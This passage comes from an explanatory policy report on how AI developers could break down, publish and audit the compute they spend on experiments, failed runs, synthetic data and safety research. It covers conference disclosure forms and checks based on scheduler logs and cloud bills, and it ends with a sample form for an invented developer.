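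GPU-hours are the most practical unit because developers can take them from job records, but hours on different processors should stay separate. The 2026 compute reporting form for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, requests a single total of "GPU+CPU hours". For *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) used about 1,872 GPU-hours to train their models and 50,595 CPU-hours to generate the data. Training would make up less than 4% of the combined total, although an H100 GPU does far more arithmetic in an hour than a CPU does.

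A breakdown also has to account for jobs that fit more than one category. The CVPR form has separate lines for fine-tuning and hyperparameter search, so a learning-rate search for a fine-tuned model could go under either. López-Rauhut and colleagues avoided this problem for Moshi by dividing the same compute twice, once by what the chips were doing (training, validation or evaluation) and once by the purpose of the work. A developer could similarly divide its compute once by stage and once by purpose.

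The simplest rule is to report jobs that serve both safety and capability on a separate line. In the earlier example, where safety's share could be anything from 4% to 24%, the developer would report 4% for dedicated safety research and 20% for mixed work.

Developers should report experiments shared by several models once, for the whole family, because any way of dividing them is partly arbitrary. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule in *Discovered, Not Designed*, which describes a system developed at Meta that uses AI models to search for better model designs. They count the tuning of the shared starting models separately and include retries and failed attempts in the total for the search that produced them.

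Failed runs need a line and a definition that makes clear whether abandoned ideas count, as they did not in Kyutai's figure for Moshi.

Synthetic data and teacher models need separate lines too, because leaving out a teacher's training creates what Casper and colleagues call the "distillation loophole". If the teacher already appears in another model's total, the developer can note this on the form so that readers don't count it twice. Casper and colleagues would exclude models and data that anyone can obtain for free, partly because records of how others made them are often poor. They suggest an exception for resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained base model and then leave its compute out of the total.

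One of their principles lets developers exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, so that a company does not cross a legal threshold by doing more safety testing. A breakdown should not follow this principle, because it would then have no figure for dedicated safety work, which is one of the main things the public might want to know. The form should include this compute and mark it, so that a regulator can subtract it when applying a threshold.

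The form should also give costs in dollars. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other. Hiring people to write text is more expensive than generating it with a model, but it avoids using a lot of compute. A company that hired more writers would report a smaller share of compute for data work, even if it spent more on data overall.

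Casper and colleagues allow reasonable estimates where exact records are unavailable. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for another company's model to write training examples. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would buy 500,000 GPU-hours if all of it went to compute and 250,000 if half did. The form should give that range and the assumption behind it.

They also want regulators to update the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. If the definitions behind a public breakdown changed that often, it would be hard to compare a company's figures over time. A developer could reduce the problem by reporting one period under both the old and the new definitions.

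### What research papers already report

Researchers have filled in forms like this for several years. Those submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, complete a checklist that covers whether their paper gives enough information about the compute needed to reproduce its experiments. Under the checklist's guidelines, they should also disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

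The answers vary in what they reveal:

| Paper | Answer | What it says about the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | yes | gives totals for training and data generation, but does not mention other runs |
| *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) | yes | acknowledges preliminary experiments but leaves them out of the totals |
| *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) | no | gives the time for each run but no project total |
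| *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) | no | says the local cluster did not log compute |

These four papers are not a representative sample, but they show a flaw in the question. A paper's answer can be "yes" even if it leaves out preliminary work, because the question is about reproducing the experiments and the request for the project's total compute appears only in the guidelines. A form for AI developers should include a direct question about the total. The last answer also shows that a developer has to start keeping records before the project begins.

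The CVPR form has an optional section for total development compute, including failed attempts, and a percentage breakdown that adds up to 100%. CVPR requires only a description of the hardware and a signed confirmation, and authors who object for competitive or policy reasons can submit an explanation instead of data. In the form accompanying one 2026 workshop paper, the authors listed a single A100 and left the whole breakdown blank.

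Elsewhere, too, papers disclose hardware most often. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share that named both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Those details show how powerful a team's equipment was but not how long the team used it, so readers can't tell from them how much compute went to experiments.

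Company policy can stop researchers from disclosing as much as they want to. Peng and colleagues at Meta say that "policy restrictions" prevent them from giving exact GPU-hours. They instead report that a complete search took "thousands" of GPU-hours for language-model pre-training, "hundreds" for reinforcement learning and "tens" for predicting how long people watch videos. They could therefore publish rough figures for experimental compute without breaking company policy.

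### How much to publish

A developer or regulator could choose among several levels of detail:

| Format | What the public learns | What stays private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | the full split | datasets, designs and results | rivals can follow small changes |
| Broad bands | the rough size of each category | small changes between periods | the bands may be too wide to be useful |
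| Delayed shares | the full split for an older project | current priorities | problems come to light late |
| Confidential report to a regulator | nothing, or industry totals | each company's split | the public has to trust the regulator |
| Audited summary | a few shares and an auditor's opinion | job records and detailed categories | it depends on the auditor's access and independence |

Orders of magnitude show the scale of a project but give only a rough idea of how its compute was divided. If a developer reported "thousands" of GPU-hours for experiments and "hundreds" for the final run, experiments could be anywhere from 50% to 99% of the total. Reporting a range for each share is more useful. If experiments took 75–90% of the compute, for example, a reader can calculate that the whole project used 4 to 10 times as much as the final run.

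Bands also hide less than they seem to if a company publishes other details. In Peng and colleagues' language-model test, each full-size run trained a model with 185 million parameters on 97.4 billion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They used Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as H100s, so a run would take about 74 GPU-hours at 41% utilization. One method they compared attempted 70 full-size runs, which would take about 5,200 GPU-hours. Actual utilization may have differed, but an outsider can still narrow a band of "thousands" of GPU-hours considerably.

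Publishing compute figures after a delay would protect a company's current plans and still leave time to check a multi-year pledge. If OpenAI had published the first year's figure for its four-year safety pledge after a one-year delay, the figure would have appeared in July 2025, two years before the pledge ended.

Confidential reports give companies the most protection, and regulators can still publish patterns across companies. CVPR takes this approach, publishing only aggregated results and deleting the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, a blog post by an attendee, mlhonk, reports that the survey showed papers from teams with more GPUs were more likely to be accepted. That is useful to know about the field, but an industry total could not show whether one company had kept its promises. Casper and colleagues also warn that sending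 sensitive information to regulators creates a security risk.

For the largest developers, the best compromise is probably an audited summary with a few rounded shares of compute, published some months after a model's release. It would answer the main public questions, and the auditor would keep the detailed records.

### Checking the figures

It is easier to check whether a developer counted all its compute than whether it categorized that compute correctly. An auditor would need several kinds of records because each kind is incomplete.

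#### Job-scheduler logs

A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its log can show who started each job, how many chips the job held and for how long. An auditor can multiply chips by hours to get each job's GPU-hours, then compare the total with the cluster's capacity. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 21.6 million GPU-hours over 90 days. If the logged jobs total 17 million, the developer has to explain the other 4.6 million as idle time, repairs or jobs missing from the log.

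This comparison would catch runs that a developer left out of its total. A developer could evade it by using a cluster that the auditor doesn't know about. The developer could also delete a job from the logs and report the missing hours as idle time, so the auditor needs logs that staff cannot edit. Logs are less informative when a team reserves chips for one long job and runs dozens of different experiments inside it.

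Logs from experiment-tracking software can help check a breakdown. CVPR invites authors to submit logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, because they show how busy the GPUs were. The anonymization tool for these logs removes names, file paths and project names. This protects authors but also removes clues about what each run was for, so a company's auditor would need the original logs.

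#### Labels assigned when a job starts

When staff submit a job, they could choose its stage and purpose from a fixed list and record whether a person or an AI agent launched it. If someone changed a label later, the system would keep the original. This would expose a company that relabelled ordinary post-training as safety work after realising it would miss a target. Some changes would be legitimate, since a trial that goes well can become the final run.

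Labels would not stop staff from choosing the wrong category at the start. To test for this, an auditor could pick jobs at random, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen in proportion to their GPU-hours. If 10% of the GPU-hours had false labels, the chance of picking at least one such job in 50 draws would be

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The auditor would then have to recognise the false label from the job's code, data and results. That should be easy for a learning-rate search labelled as red-teaming, but much harder for a post-training run that really serves two purposes.

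#### Cloud bills

Cloud bills are useful evidence because they come from a company other than the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud provider estimates how much compute a customer used. That total is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was doing. Splitting the total by activity requires further information about each job.

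A cloud provider's bills would show if a developer had reported fewer GPU-hours than it bought. They wouldn't cover compute from a second provider, a partner company or the developer's own data centre. An auditor could look for that compute in the developer's full accounts, and check the figures for the developer's own data centres against chip purchases and electricity bills.

#### Consistency tests

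Anyone can test a published form by calculating the utilization and the price per GPU-hour that its figures imply. A utilization above 100% is impossible, and a price many times the market rate suggests that the dollars and GPU-hours cover different work. Tests like these exposed the conflicts in Writer's answers to the transparency index. They are good at catching misplaced exponents, missing stages and unclear definitions.

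Cross-checks between FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars are much weaker against deliberate deception. A developer could invent the GPU-hours and then calculate FLOP and dollars to match. The figures should therefore come from separate records: FLOP from the model's size and training tokens, GPU-hours from the scheduler, and dollars from invoices. Even then, moving a million GPU-hours from "failed runs" to "safety research" would leave all three totals unchanged, so only the labels and the auditor's sample could reveal it.

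### A sample form

Tarn AI is an invented developer that rents all its chips. Its form covers one family of two models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Tarn-2 Large (60 billion active parameters) and Tarn-2 Small (8 billion), each pre-trained on 12 trillion tokens |
| Period | March 1, 2025 (first job) to June 30, 2026 (release) |
| Total | 20 million H100 GPU-hours held by jobs, ±5% because some early logs are incomplete |
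| Final pre-training | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cloud invoices | $47.3 million for 21.5 million GPU-hours |
| Shared experiments | counted once for both models |
| Mixed jobs | 0.8 million GPU-hours of post-training with both safety and capability goals, included in the post-training lines |
| Left out | serving customers, and making the open datasets that Tarn downloaded |

| Work | GPU-hours | Share | Error (percentage points) |
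|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 3.4 million | 17% | ±1 |
| Final post-training | 0.6 million | 3% | ±1 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 million | 10% | ±1 |
| Teacher models | 1.4 million | 7% | ±1 |
| Data-mixture trials | 3.0 million | 15% | ±3 |
| Hyperparameter search | 1.6 million | 8% | ±2 |
| Other pre-training experiments | 3.0 million | 15% | ±3 |
| Post-training experiments | 2.4 million | 12% | ±2 |
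| Failed runs (results unusable) | 1.2 million | 6% | ±2 |
| Evaluation | 0.8 million | 4% | ±1 |
| Dedicated safety research | 0.6 million | 3% | ±1 |
| Total | 20.0 million | 100% | |

The form passes the basic tests. The final pre-training runs imply 40% utilization, and the invoices imply $2.20 per GPU-hour. Tarn paid for 1.5 million GPU-hours that no job in its logs used, about 7% of what it bought. An auditor would ask how much of that time was idle and how much was used by jobs in the missing logs.

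Readers can also apply their own definitions. Safety's share is 3% if they count only dedicated research and 7% if they add all the mixed jobs. The final runs took 20% of the compute, or 37% counting the synthetic data and teacher models used for them.
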